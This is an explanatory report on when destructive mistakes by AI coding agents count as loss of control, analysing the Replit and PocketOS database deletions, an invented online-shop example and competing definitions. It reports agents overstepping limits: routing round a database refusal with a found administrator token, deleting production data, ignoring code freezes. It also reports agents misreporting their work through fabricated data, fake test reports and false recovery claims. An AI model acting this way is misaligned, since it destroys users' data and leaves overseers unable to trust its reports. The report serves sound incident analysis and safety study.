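# When a Destructive Mistake by an AI Coding Agent Counts as Loss of Control

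## What coding and operations agents do, and how they come to delete things

A coding agent is an AI model that writes and changes software by running commands on a computer itself, step by step, whereas an ordinary chatbot gives a person text to copy. An operations agent works the same way to keep systems running, for example by moving data or restarting a failed service. Well-known products include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, a code editor that can run models from several companies. Users give these agents access to real servers and databases, and several times since 2025, agents have destroyed data their users wanted to keep, with no attacker involved. In this report, a destructive mishap means an event of this kind.

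Some people call these mishaps "loss of control", the term AI safety researchers use for AI systems that humans can no longer direct. Others see them as ordinary software failures, or blame operators who were careless with their passwords. Much of the disagreement depends on how the agents work.

### The loop

An agent's model only produces text, and a program called the harness turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, one of which runs any command a person could type into a terminal. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the earlier text, and sends it all back to the model. This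 cycle repeats until the model replies with a final message, and a single user request can set off hundreds of commands.

Anthropic's developer guide *Agent loop* gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures, reads the two files involved, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that all three pass. Each command depends on the output of the one before, so nobody knows at the start which commands the agent will run.

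According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can do anything its user could do from the command line, so in practice it works with the user's own logins. When the harness refuses a command, the model receives the refusal as text, like any other result. Anthropic notes that the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Trying different approaches helps an agent fix bugs, but it can also lead the agent from a small error to a large one.

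### Live systems, copies and ways back

Software companies usually keep at least two versions of a system. Production is the live version that customers use. Staging is a close copy where developers try out changes first, so that mistakes do no harm. But the separation depends on settings, and code under test sometimes connects to the production database. At delicate times, such as the days before a release, a team may also declare a code freeze, a period in which it restricts or forbids changes.

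Programs identify themselves to one another with access tokens. A token is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request instead of a name and password, and anyone who has the string can use it. The service that receives the request looks up what the token gives access to, which can range from a single function to a whole account.

Engineers recover deleted data from a copy. A backup is a copy of the data, ideally kept in a separate place. A snapshot records the state of a disk or database at one moment, and often sits on the same system as the original. A rollback returns a system to an earlier state, but rolling back the software does not bring back deleted customer records, which somebody has to restore from a copy of the data. *Data Integrity*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, notes that stale backups lose data and that people care about the restore.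 Engineers therefore set targets for how long a restoration may take and how much recent data it may lose, and Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends testing restores against both.

Agents have their own undo function, but it doesn't cover everything they can change. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore the old version, but Anthropic warns that this does not extend to remote systems such as databases. A user can undo a bad code edit with two key presses but can't recover a deleted table of orders that way.

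Developers also routinely use commands that destroy data, such as when they wipe and rebuild test databases. Prisma, which makes software that connects programs to databases, has long shipped a reset command that deletes and recreates a database. In August 2025, the company announced that the command now stops and requires explicit confirmation when it detects that one of several popular AI agents is running it (Prisma, 2025).

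### From an error message to a missing table

In this invented example, a small online shop has a staging database and a production database. A developer asks an agent to get the tests passing in staging and to change nothing in production.

1. The agent runs the tests. One fails, because the table of orders lacks a column that the new code expects.
2. The agent runs the migration tool, a program that brings the tables into line with the code. The tool stops with an error: the table does not match its records, and a reset would fix this.
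3. The agent tries to delete the orders table so that the tool can rebuild it. The database refuses, because the agent's login does not own the table.
4. The agent searches the project folder for a login that does. In an old settings file it finds a database address and an administrator's token, which a colleague left there a year earlier.
5. The agent switches to that address and token and repeats the command. The database accepts it and deletes the table.
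6. The migration tool builds a new, empty orders table with the right column. The tests pass, and the agent reports that it has fixed the problem.

The address in the old file was that of the production database.

Step 3 is how such databases normally behave. According to PostgreSQL's *Privileges*, that widely used database requires separate grants for reading, adding and deleting rows, while the right to destroy a table comes with owning it. The safeguard worked at step 3 but failed at step 5 because the agent had found a stronger credential, and the database could not detect that the agent was not supposed to have it.

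A human developer might have done any of the first three things. The fourth is more doubtful, and a careful person would have checked the address before the fifth. The agent mistook the address for staging and never set out to delete production data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a similar real case, in which an agent working in staging encountered a credential mismatch and deleted a storage volume that turned out to hold the production data of PocketOS, a small software company.

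### Instruction and permission

The developer's "change nothing in production" was an instruction. It entered the model's input as text, alongside error messages and file contents, so it could influence what the model tried but could not block any action. The agent's permissions, meaning what it could technically do, depended on its credentials. Once it picked up the administrator's token, its permissions allowed it to delete the production table, although the instruction still ruled that out.

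Anthropic makes the same distinction in its manual for Claude Code. The harness enforces the permission rules, whereas written instructions shape what the model attempts and "don't change what Claude Code allows". Authorized scope is a third concept, meaning the set of actions the operator has approved, whether or not others are technically possible. In the example, it covered only staging. An agent can exceed its authorized scope only where its permissions are broader, and they often are, because a broad login is more convenient than a narrow one that makes the agent stop.

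Security engineers agree on which of these to rely on. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the principle of *least privilege* in its glossary as restricting access to the minimum necessary for the assigned task. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, applies this principle to AI in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. A typical fault it describes is a tool that only needs to read a database but connects with an identity that can also change and delete its contents. OWASP advises having the database or other receiving system check whether an action is allowed, rather than leaving that judgment to the model. Practitioners seem more concerned about this than before. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

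Some permission rules are weaker than users may think. A Claude Code user can block every command that begins with "git push", which publishes code changes. But the rule only matches text, so the same command with an extra option between "git" and "push" gets through, and Anthropic cautions that such a rule is not a security boundary. Limits set below the harness, in the operating system or the database, are firmer. Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can touch from when it must ask. According to the slides, what it can touch should be limited by the operating system, "not by good intentions". Requiring an agent to ask is less effective when people see many prompts, because they start to approve them without reading.

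Prisma's confirmation prompt of August 2025 still let the reset go ahead if somebody approved it. In version 8, Prisma removed the reset command altogether, but an agent with the owner's credential could still send a deletion command directly to the database.

People can therefore describe the same event differently, depending on whether they focus on the agent's instructions or its permissions. They may see an AI system that did what a human had told it not to do, or a company that left an administrator's token in a settings file.

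### How an instruction can drop out

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent's history of commands and outputs fills it quickly. When the history grows too long, the harness performs context compaction, replacing the history with a shorter version, usually a summary. Bolin reports that Codex now does this automatically past a set length, and Claude Code does so too. Anthropic warns that compaction may lose specific instructions from early in a conversation, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness sends again with every request.

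Summaries can easily lose a rule such as "do not touch the live system", because they naturally record the goal and the progress towards it, and the rule is neither. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when this happens. The team, at the Chinese company Tencent, cites the deletion of a production database during a code freeze on the coding platform Replit in July 2025 as one of its motives. It gave five models simulated tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a rule against some further step. In one task, the agent had to prepare a rollback of a failed release without carrying it out, and to wait for the release owner if a check in staging failed. The check always failed, and a tool for rolling back production then became available. The model rolled back production when the summary left out the rule, but the same model asked the release owner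 first when the summary kept it.

Across ten tasks of this kind, agents broke the rule in 62% of runs when it was missing and in none when the full rule was in view. On the four tasks where agents had gone wrong most often, the team also tested a summary that kept the rule. Agents broke the rule in 0% of those runs, compared with 87% when the summary left it out, so summarizing did not itself cause the violations.

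The experimenters made the summaries omit the rule, so the 62% measures how often agents break a rule they can no longer see, not how often commercial products lose such rules. The systems were also simulated. An earlier round with six other tasks gave a less clean result, with agents taking the forbidden step in 9% of runs even when the rule was still visible, compared with 55% when it was gone. In that round, the rate was zero whenever the environment offered no forbidden action. This follows from the design, since an agent cannot do what its tools do not allow, but it is also the practical case for limiting permissions.

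After compaction, an order the user remembers giving may no longer be in the model's input when the agent runs the destructive command. Anyone judging the mishap afterwards can only find out from the logs whether it was still there.

### What it means for a question to resolve

On forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold, people assign probabilities to future events. Each question has a closing date and resolution criteria, the written rules that decide the answer. Somebody later compares what happened with these rules and declares the answer to be yes or no. This declaration is called the resolution, and the forecasters' scores depend on it.

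If the online shop loses its orders table in 2027, people may agree on every command the agent ran and still disagree on the answer to the question "Will an AI agent cause a loss-of-control incident before 2028?" One forecaster may have said 90% because they expected more deleted databases, and another 5% because they expected no AI system to resist being switched off. Both could have expected the same events, in which case the gap between their forecasts reflects little more than different readings of "loss of control".

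The label matters for regulation as well as forecasting. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, point out that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify and report, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk. Yet they found no common definition. They worry that counting every deleted table would create false alarms and lead people to dismiss loss of control as a speculative threat, while counting only catastrophes would leave early warnings unrecorded.

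Scale, defiance and irreversibility are the obvious criteria for deciding when a destructive mistake counts as loss of control. Scale is how many people an event affects and how badly, and is often expressed in money. Defiance is acting against an instruction that the agent still has in view, understands and recognizes as applying. Irreversibility can mean damage that nobody can undo, such as the loss of data with no surviving copy, or a state in which people can no longer stop or redirect the system.

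## Two deletions in detail: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

Two of the most discussed destructive mistakes by AI coding agents happened in July 2025 and April 2026. In the first, Replit's agent emptied a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. In the second, an agent running in Cursor deleted the storage of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Both victims described the incident on X within two days, and both recovered their data. Both agents wrote apologies that the press quoted at length. Many retellings omit the recovery or repeat an agent's account of itself as if it had been verified, so this section identifies the source of each claim.

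### Lemkin's nine days on Replit

Replit's customers describe an app in ordinary language, and an agent writes it, runs it and puts it online, which the industry calls vibe coding. Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community and events business for software entrepreneurs, tried Replit in July 2025 and posted about it daily. His app was a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company report quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Stack reported that the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

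The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) recounts Lemkin's posts, which were happy at first. By Day 7 he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan and was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. On Day 8, which TechTarget dates to 17 July, he complained that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day". He said it had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports and misreported a unit test, a small automatic check on one piece of code.

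Lemkin reported the deletion on 18 July, Day 9, in a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*. Looking back on the previous day, he wrote that the agent kept ignoring code freezes, but that by the end of the day they had much improved the core pages, "And then — it deleted our production database." In another post he wondered whether Replit had deleted it "between my last session and now". The deletion therefore probably happened late on 17 July or overnight, and Lemkin doesn't seem to have been watching.

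The code freeze was only an instruction typed to the agent, and nothing in the agent's permissions enforced it. SaaStr concedes in its own account that a true freeze was impossible to enforce within Replit's architecture. Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July and wrote that the agent broke it seconds after he had posted about the problem.

Lemkin never posted his full prompts or the whole sequence of events, as The Stack pointed out, so outsiders haven't seen exactly what he typed. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the wording many articles quote, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", appears in a list of broken directives that the agent wrote afterwards.

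The agent is also the main source for what it did. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes its message: "I ran npm run db:push without your permission because I panicked". A script with that name usually migrates a database, and it can destroy data in the process. The agent said it panicked because database queries came back empty, and SaaStr also puts the empty results before the destructive commands. Taken literally, this means that the data was already missing, or at least not showing up, before the agent ran the command it blamed. But the queries may have failed for some other reason. It's impossible to tell without the logs, and a model's explanation after the event may not describe the real cause.

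Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July, writing that the company's agent "in development deleted data from the production database". According to SaaStr, Lemkin's company, the agent could do this because the app had a single database for both development and live use. SaaStr had never imagined that it would be set up this way.

The reported size of the loss comes from the agent, which gave the figures of 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies. SaaStr later repeated both, including the plus sign. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", a phrase that ended up in headlines. Lemkin's trial was only nine days old, though some of the contact records may have been older than the app. Other outlets, including Gizmodo, reported in their headlines that the agent had wiped the company's codebase, but Lemkin had complained about the loss of its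 database.

### When the agent invented the data

The dates don't support the common account that the agent deleted the database and then filled it with fictional people to hide the deletion.

Lemkin complained that the agent produced fake data and fake reports during the working day of 17 July, and his post puts the deletion at the end of that day. Tom's Hardware also reports that he listed made-up data among the agent's habits on Day 8, before he found the database gone on Day 9. He said the fakes covered up bugs in the app.

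The best-known fake, a set of 4,000 records of people who did not exist, comes from a video that Lemkin posted on LinkedIn. According to Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025), he says in the video that he spent 80 hours vibe coding "last week" and that the agent lied to him all weekend. That weekend was probably 12 and 13 July, several days before the database disappeared. SaaStr also used "80 hours of vibe coding" in its headline for an episode of the investment podcast 20VC with Lemkin, which 20VC (2025) posted on the afternoon of 17 July, European time, before he reported any deletion. SaaStr's account of the whole affair gives a total of more than 100 hours. The date is an inference from these matching numbers, and Lemkin could have used the same words loosely in a video made on 20 July.

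The dating also matters for Lemkin's claim, in the same video, that he told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to do it. The Register places the remark next to its account of the fictional people, which suggests that "it" meant inventing data. SaaStr later linked the warnings to the code freeze. No source shows eleven warnings against deleting the database, though readers often get that impression.

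Lemkin also accused the agent of hiding the deletion. On 18 July he wrote that it "hid and lied about it" and had claimed that unit tests passed, and that he only found out when a batch job failed and he pressed for a reason. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) quotes these posts. One of the agent's messages partly fits the accusation. Before it named its own command as the cause, it told Lemkin that the database now appeared empty and that something must have cleared the data since his last login. But an agent that no longer had its earlier commands in its context could have produced the same message, and nobody has published the log that would show whether this agent still had them.

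### How Lemkin got the data back

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database and that it had destroyed every version. He believed this at first, but on 19 July he posted that Replit had been wrong and "the rollback did work".

Lemkin could have learned this from Replit's quick-start guide. The Stack quotes the guide, which describes rollback as a feature of the development environment that returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and undoes database changes too. Lemkin's live data was in the development database, which exposed it to the agent but probably also meant that a rollback could restore it. SaaStr lists the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation among the causes of the trouble. According to SFist (2025), Replit attributed the false statement to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up plausible facts.

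Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, Fast Company credits Replit, and SFist reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup. These may all describe one event, in which Lemkin used a Replit feature that relies on stored copies. SaaStr calls the recovery successful, but no one seems to have published a count of the records before and after, so the only evidence that it was complete is Lemkin's satisfaction with it.

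Masad replied publicly on 20 July. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. He wrote that Replit had backups and offered "a one-click restore for your entire project state". He had contacted Lemkin on Friday morning, 18 July, and promised a refund and a postmortem, an engineering report on what went wrong and how to prevent it.

Replit changed several things quickly:

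- It began to give apps separate development and production databases, at first as a beta feature for new apps. Replit's current documentation says that agent sessions connect to the development database.
- It gave the agent access to its documentation. The change appears in Replit (2025), the company's changelog for 1 August, together with a redesigned screen that makes the two databases easier to tell apart.
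- It announced a mode for planning and chat in which the agent cannot change the project. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it amounted to a real code freeze.

Replit does not appear to have published the postmortem. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), an index of company blogs, lists seven posts by Replit that month. The closest to the subject is a 589-word post, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*. Plushcap's summary of it describes new features and does not mention the sequence of commands. Fast Company titled its report as an account of what "really happened", but the passage in circulation adds only that the incident was not a catastrophic software failure and that Replit could recover the data. Replit presumably has the logs. If it carried out the review, it seems to have kept the results to itself or shared them with Lemkin.

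Lemkin had written that he would never trust Replit again, but he was using it again within days. On a later podcast, he concluded that agents "cannot be left alone with production data", SaaStr reports. The Stack was less impressed by the incident and thought "production" was too grand a term for a pet project that an enthusiast had built in a few days.

### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

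Car rental firms use PocketOS for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking, and some had subscribed for five years. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the following sequence of events in a long account published a day after the deletion, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

On the afternoon of Friday, 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment when it came across a mismatched credential, such as a login or key. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed an access token to do so, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses with Railway's command-line tool, and Crane says the company did not know it could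 also delete storage.

The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface that programs use to send Railway commands, to delete a volume. Railway's system required no confirmation. The volume held the production database, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place. By Crane's account, the database and its backups were gone in nine seconds, and the newest copy PocketOS could still use was three months old.

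Railway has confirmed most of this in a blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, in which Abdelwahab prints the same command and accepts that the API ran it immediately, with no way to undo it. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion. In sungkhum's thread on the company's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway employee made the same point to a worried customer.

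The two companies disagree about the token. Crane writes that nobody can limit a Railway token to one kind of operation or one environment, so "every token is effectively root", meaning it has an administrator's unlimited access. Abdelwahab counts four levels of access, from a whole account down to one environment within a project. PocketOS's token was at the top level. Railway says that "the right scope existed" but that its setup process did not make the choice obvious. The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because Railway describes limits on where a token works, while Crane mainly wanted limits on what it can do there. A token limited to the staging environment should have stopped the agent if the volume belonged only to production, but Railway describes no token that could change web addresses without also being able to delete things.

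Neither company has explained how an agent working in staging came to specify a production volume. In its written reply to Crane, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's ID. They may have shared it, or the agent may have picked up the wrong ID along with the token. Crane also doesn't say whether anyone at PocketOS approved the command before it ran or had set Cursor to run commands without asking.

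### From thirty hours to three days

Crane wrote in his post that "30+ hours" after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Articles about PocketOS often report this figure as the length of an outage, but by then PocketOS had already restored its three-month-old backup, and Crane described his customers as operational, "with significant data gaps".

Three months of reservations and new sign-ups were missing, so when people arrived to pick up cars on the Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system also went on billing some newer customers who no longer had an account in the restored database. He expected that problem alone to take weeks to clean up.

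Railway then found the data. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him about the recovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab writes that the customer is "back up with all their data", and Railway confirmed the restoration in an email to Live Science, which reported it in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS had therefore been without its recent data for about three days. It had no working system for part of that time, but Crane doesn't specify how long.

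Crane had reason to think the backups were destroyed, since Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. But according to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made them "look unavailable" on the customer's screen. Railway also keeps separate disaster backups off site for every customer, including those who haven't set up any backups. It has not disclosed which copy it used. Neither company has described how they combined the recovered database with the bookings that PocketOS's customers had re-entered over the weekend.

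Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API and to backups, and says it will review how customers choose a token's scope. Cursor seems not to have made a comparable statement. Tom's Hardware noted after the recovery that it had seen nothing from either Cursor or Anthropic, and Live Science was still waiting for Anthropic's reply. Crane's is therefore the only public account of Cursor's part in the deletion. He quotes Cursor's documentation on "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands which might destroy a production environment, but doesn't say whether PocketOS had switched them on.

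### The written rule

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and published its answer. The agent wrote that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Much of the coverage relies on this answer, which is the source of the widespread report that the agent had broken a written rule against destructive commands.

The rule that the agent quoted is narrower. It begins "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", gives a forced push and a hard reset as examples, and makes an exception for cases where the user explicitly asks. Git is a tool programmers use to track versions of their code. The agent deleted the volume with a web request to Railway, which is not a git command. In its reply, it connected the rule to the deletion by arguing that deleting a database volume is far worse than a forced push. Most people would agree, and would expect a sensible colleague to see this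 without being told. But the argument relies on the rule's purpose, because its wording did not cover the deletion.

Crane says the quoted rules are consistent with both Cursor's published instructions to its agent and PocketOS's own rules for the project. He doesn't print the project rules, so they may have included something broader. The agent's reply opens with another quoted line, a profane order never to guess, which may be one of the project rules. Later, Crane shortens Cursor's rule to "don't run destructive operations", and this looser version is the one people usually repeat.

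Lemkin's case seems different in this respect. He had told the agent, in some form, not to change anything without permission, and emptying a database is plainly a change. In the PocketOS case, no one has produced an instruction that explicitly forbade the deletion, though Crane can show that nobody asked for it.

### What the incident databases made of it

Researchers and forecasters often look up such cases in public collections. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports and classifies them automatically. Its summaries are labeled "AI generated" and include a notice that they do not represent the OECD's official views. The AI Incident Database, a separate project, has human editors who group news reports under numbered incidents.

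The monitor's entries are unreliable on the points that matter most here. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* gives "permanent data loss" as a reason for counting the event as an incident, although Lemkin had announced on 19 July that the rollback worked and Masad had written the next day that backups existed. According to the same entry, the agent fabricated data "to cover up the error", which reverses the order of events. For PocketOS, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss but doesn't mention the recovery. The entry is dated 27 April, the day Crane announced that the data was back. It also files the event under real estate, perhaps because the software linked "rental management platform" to housing.

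The human-edited database does better but has lapses. Its entry on Replit, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, reports "significant data loss" but also notes that the agent was wrong about the rollback, which delayed recovery. Every sentence of the description contains the word "reportedly". The PocketOS entry, AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, gives the correct date and mentions that Railway helped recover the data. But one of the news reports stored with it, Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25, 2026", which was a Saturday.

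These mistakes are understandable. News of a deletion spreads in the first hours, when the victim believes the data is gone, and far fewer outlets cover the restoration. An entry that software compiles from the early articles will reflect that belief unless somebody revises it. Anyone relying on the OECD's summaries would conclude that Replit's agent caused permanent data loss, but Lemkin had his data back within about two days.

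### Where the facts stand

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Established** | The agent deleted live data, as Masad confirmed. Development and live use shared one database. Lemkin complained of invented data before the deletion. The rollback worked by 19 July. | The agent used a token from an unrelated file to delete a production volume on 24 April. Railway's API asked for no confirmation. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April. |
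| **Disputed** | Whether the eleven warnings in capitals concerned the freeze or the invented people. Whether the agent hid the deletion. Whether Lemkin or Replit restored the data. | Whether PocketOS could have had a narrower token that still did the job. Whether the volume's backups were gone or only looked unavailable. Whether the written rule covered the deletion. |
| **Unknown** | Lemkin's exact prompts, and whether the freeze was still in the model's context. Which command emptied the database. Whether every record came back. | How the agent came to name a production volume. The text of PocketOS's project rules. Whether a person approved the command. Which copy Railway restored. |

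## What "loss of control" means, and which definitions these cases meet

After Replit's agent emptied Jason Lemkin's database, Lemkin kept giving it instructions and it kept responding. When Jer Crane asked Cursor's agent why it had deleted PocketOS's storage, it gave him a written reply. Nothing suggests that either man would have had trouble closing the program. But both agents had done something their users very much did not want, and nobody had stopped them in time.

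Whether a coding agent's destructive mistake counts as loss of control depends mainly on the definition. Some definitions describe a single act that nobody authorized, while others describe a lasting state in which nobody can stop or redirect an AI system. The term is confusing partly because several communities use it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) finds it among AI safety practitioners, in writing about threats to human survival, and in the engineering of safety-critical systems. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called it "poorly defined to date", and the paper notes that a chatbot getting around one of its guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event.

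### States in which nobody can stop the system

Stix and colleagues single out two definitions because many experts and institutions collaborated on them. One comes from the International AI Safety Report, an international review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The January 2025 edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described hypothetical future scenarios in which one or more AI systems are no longer under anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) replaced that last condition with the requirement that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

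Under the new wording, a scenario counts as loss of control even if people could still regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost. Stix and colleagues had noticed that the old wording left this unclear.

Both conditions concern people's control over the AI system, and neither mentions damage. If an agent deletes a database but stops when its user tells it to, it meets neither condition, however valuable the data was. The 2026 edition explicitly separates loss of control from present-day cases of AI behaving in unintended ways, which it covers in a section on reliability. The section notes that coding agents regularly make errors and that an agent's failure can do harm before any human has a chance to intervene. That is a fair description of what happened to PocketOS. Under the same edition, loss of control requires an AI system with the capability to undermine human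 control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes loss of control from the operator's perspective. It is a state in which an AI system diverges so far from its authorized constraints that the operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes". The introduction gives a slightly different version, in which the operator can no longer return the system to a previous safe state.

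PocketOS could presumably return its agent to a safe state by closing it, but it could not restore three months of bookings until Railway found a copy. For about three days, PocketOS was an operator that could not revert the outcome. If "operator" includes the hosting company, the operator could probably have reverted the outcome all along. The three writers probably did not have such cases in mind, though, because they call loss of control hypothetical and say there is not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for it.

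RAND, a research organization that advises governments, has a looser definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Oversight plainly failed in both cases, and nobody intended the consequences. Whether they were potentially catastrophic is harder to settle, because the definition doesn't specify whether to judge the event itself or the kind of failure it belongs to. Losing a car rental firm's bookings could hardly have led to a catastrophe, but an agent that behaved the same way in a hospital or a power company might cause one.

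*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) gives a stricter definition than any of these. It requires that an AI system durably operate beyond effective human control and cause irreversible consequences "rather than merely fail". This adds a condition about damage to the one about control, and the quoted phrase seems intended to exclude accidents like Lemkin's.

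*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that such definitions never explain what control is, and argues that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough. On this view, an accident could in principle be loss of control if it caused enough disruption. The Replit and PocketOS cases don't qualify because the disruption was small and brief, not because the agents weren't trying to take anything over.

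### Acts that nobody authorized

Ying and colleagues, whose experiment with missing rules in an agent's summary came up earlier, needed a definition that a computer could apply to a log. In their notation, an agent's run shows loss of control if all of the following hold at some step *t*:

- *a*ₜ ∉ *A*auth(*s*ₜ)
- Δ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ≠ ∅
- no prevention mechanism interrupts the resulting change

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the agent's environment at that step, for example which tables exist in a database, and *a*ₜ is the action the agent takes. *A*auth(*s*ₜ) is the set of actions the operator has authorized in that state, and ∉ means that the agent's action is not in that set. Δ is the change the action makes to the part of the environment that outsiders can observe, and "≠ ∅" means that something changed. In words, the agent did something unauthorized, it had an observable effect, and nothing stopped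 that effect.

In the invented online shop from the start of this report, loss of control, in this sense, occurred when the agent used the administrator's token to delete the production table. If the database had refused the command, the same attempt would not have counted. Ying and colleagues deliberately exclude blocked attempts, along with forbidden actions that the agent only considers and unsafe intentions that it only expresses. Their label therefore depends on the safeguards around the agent as much as on the agent, which makes it suitable for counting incidents but not for assessing what a model is inclined to do.

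The definition doesn't depend on the size of the harm, what the agent knew, or whether the change can be undone, so one deleted test file is enough. To score its simulated runs, the team used a slightly stricter rule that required the unauthorized action to have a "persistent or consequential effect". The formal definition includes neither adjective, so the two versions could classify a deletion differently if somebody restored the file a second later.

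In the simulations, the experimenters knew which actions were authorized because they had written the policy. Real operators rarely write out a complete list of what an agent may do. Nobody at PocketOS seems to have approved or forbidden the deletion of a production volume, so an outsider has to infer that a routine job in staging didn't authorize it. That inference is easy, but it would be much harder if a user had told an agent to "clean up the project" and the agent had deleted something the user turned out to need.

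A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 also defines loss of control by what the AI system does. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such scenarios are. As Stix and colleagues quote it, an AI system would have to do at least one of the following:

- behave contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviate from rules that its designers or operators have set
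- alter operational rules or safety constraints without authorization
- operate beyond its intended scope
- pursue goals other than the intended ones
- subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity"

Whether the bill covers Replit and PocketOS depends on whether its words about humanity apply to every item in the list or only the last. Grammatically, they apply only to the last, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues paraphrase the bill that way. On this reading, the bill would easily cover both cases, but it would also cover a chatbot that replies in French after its user has asked for English, so a court would probably hesitate to accept this reading. However, "otherwise" could imply that the earlier items are also examples of behavior harmful to humanity, in which case neither deletion would come close to qualifying.

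### The European wording and Apollo's three degrees

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the other definition with broad backing. It defines loss of control as the risk that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code or in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

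The "or" means that losing one of the three abilities is enough. The sentence includes no requirement about harm, cost or duration. "Reliably" is the hardest word to apply, because the code sets no failure rate. If an agent follows 999 instructions and breaks the thousandth, it is unclear whether its user has lost the ability to direct it reliably. A strict reader could also argue that nobody has ever been able to direct these models reliably, so nobody can have lost that ability.

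Stix and colleagues applied both definitions to the Replit deletion. They concluded that it meets the EU definition because the user could not reliably direct the agent. They also concluded that it doesn't meet the Safety Report's definition, even on the broadest reading, because regaining control was simple. They used the report's 2025 edition, but the 2026 wording gives the same result.

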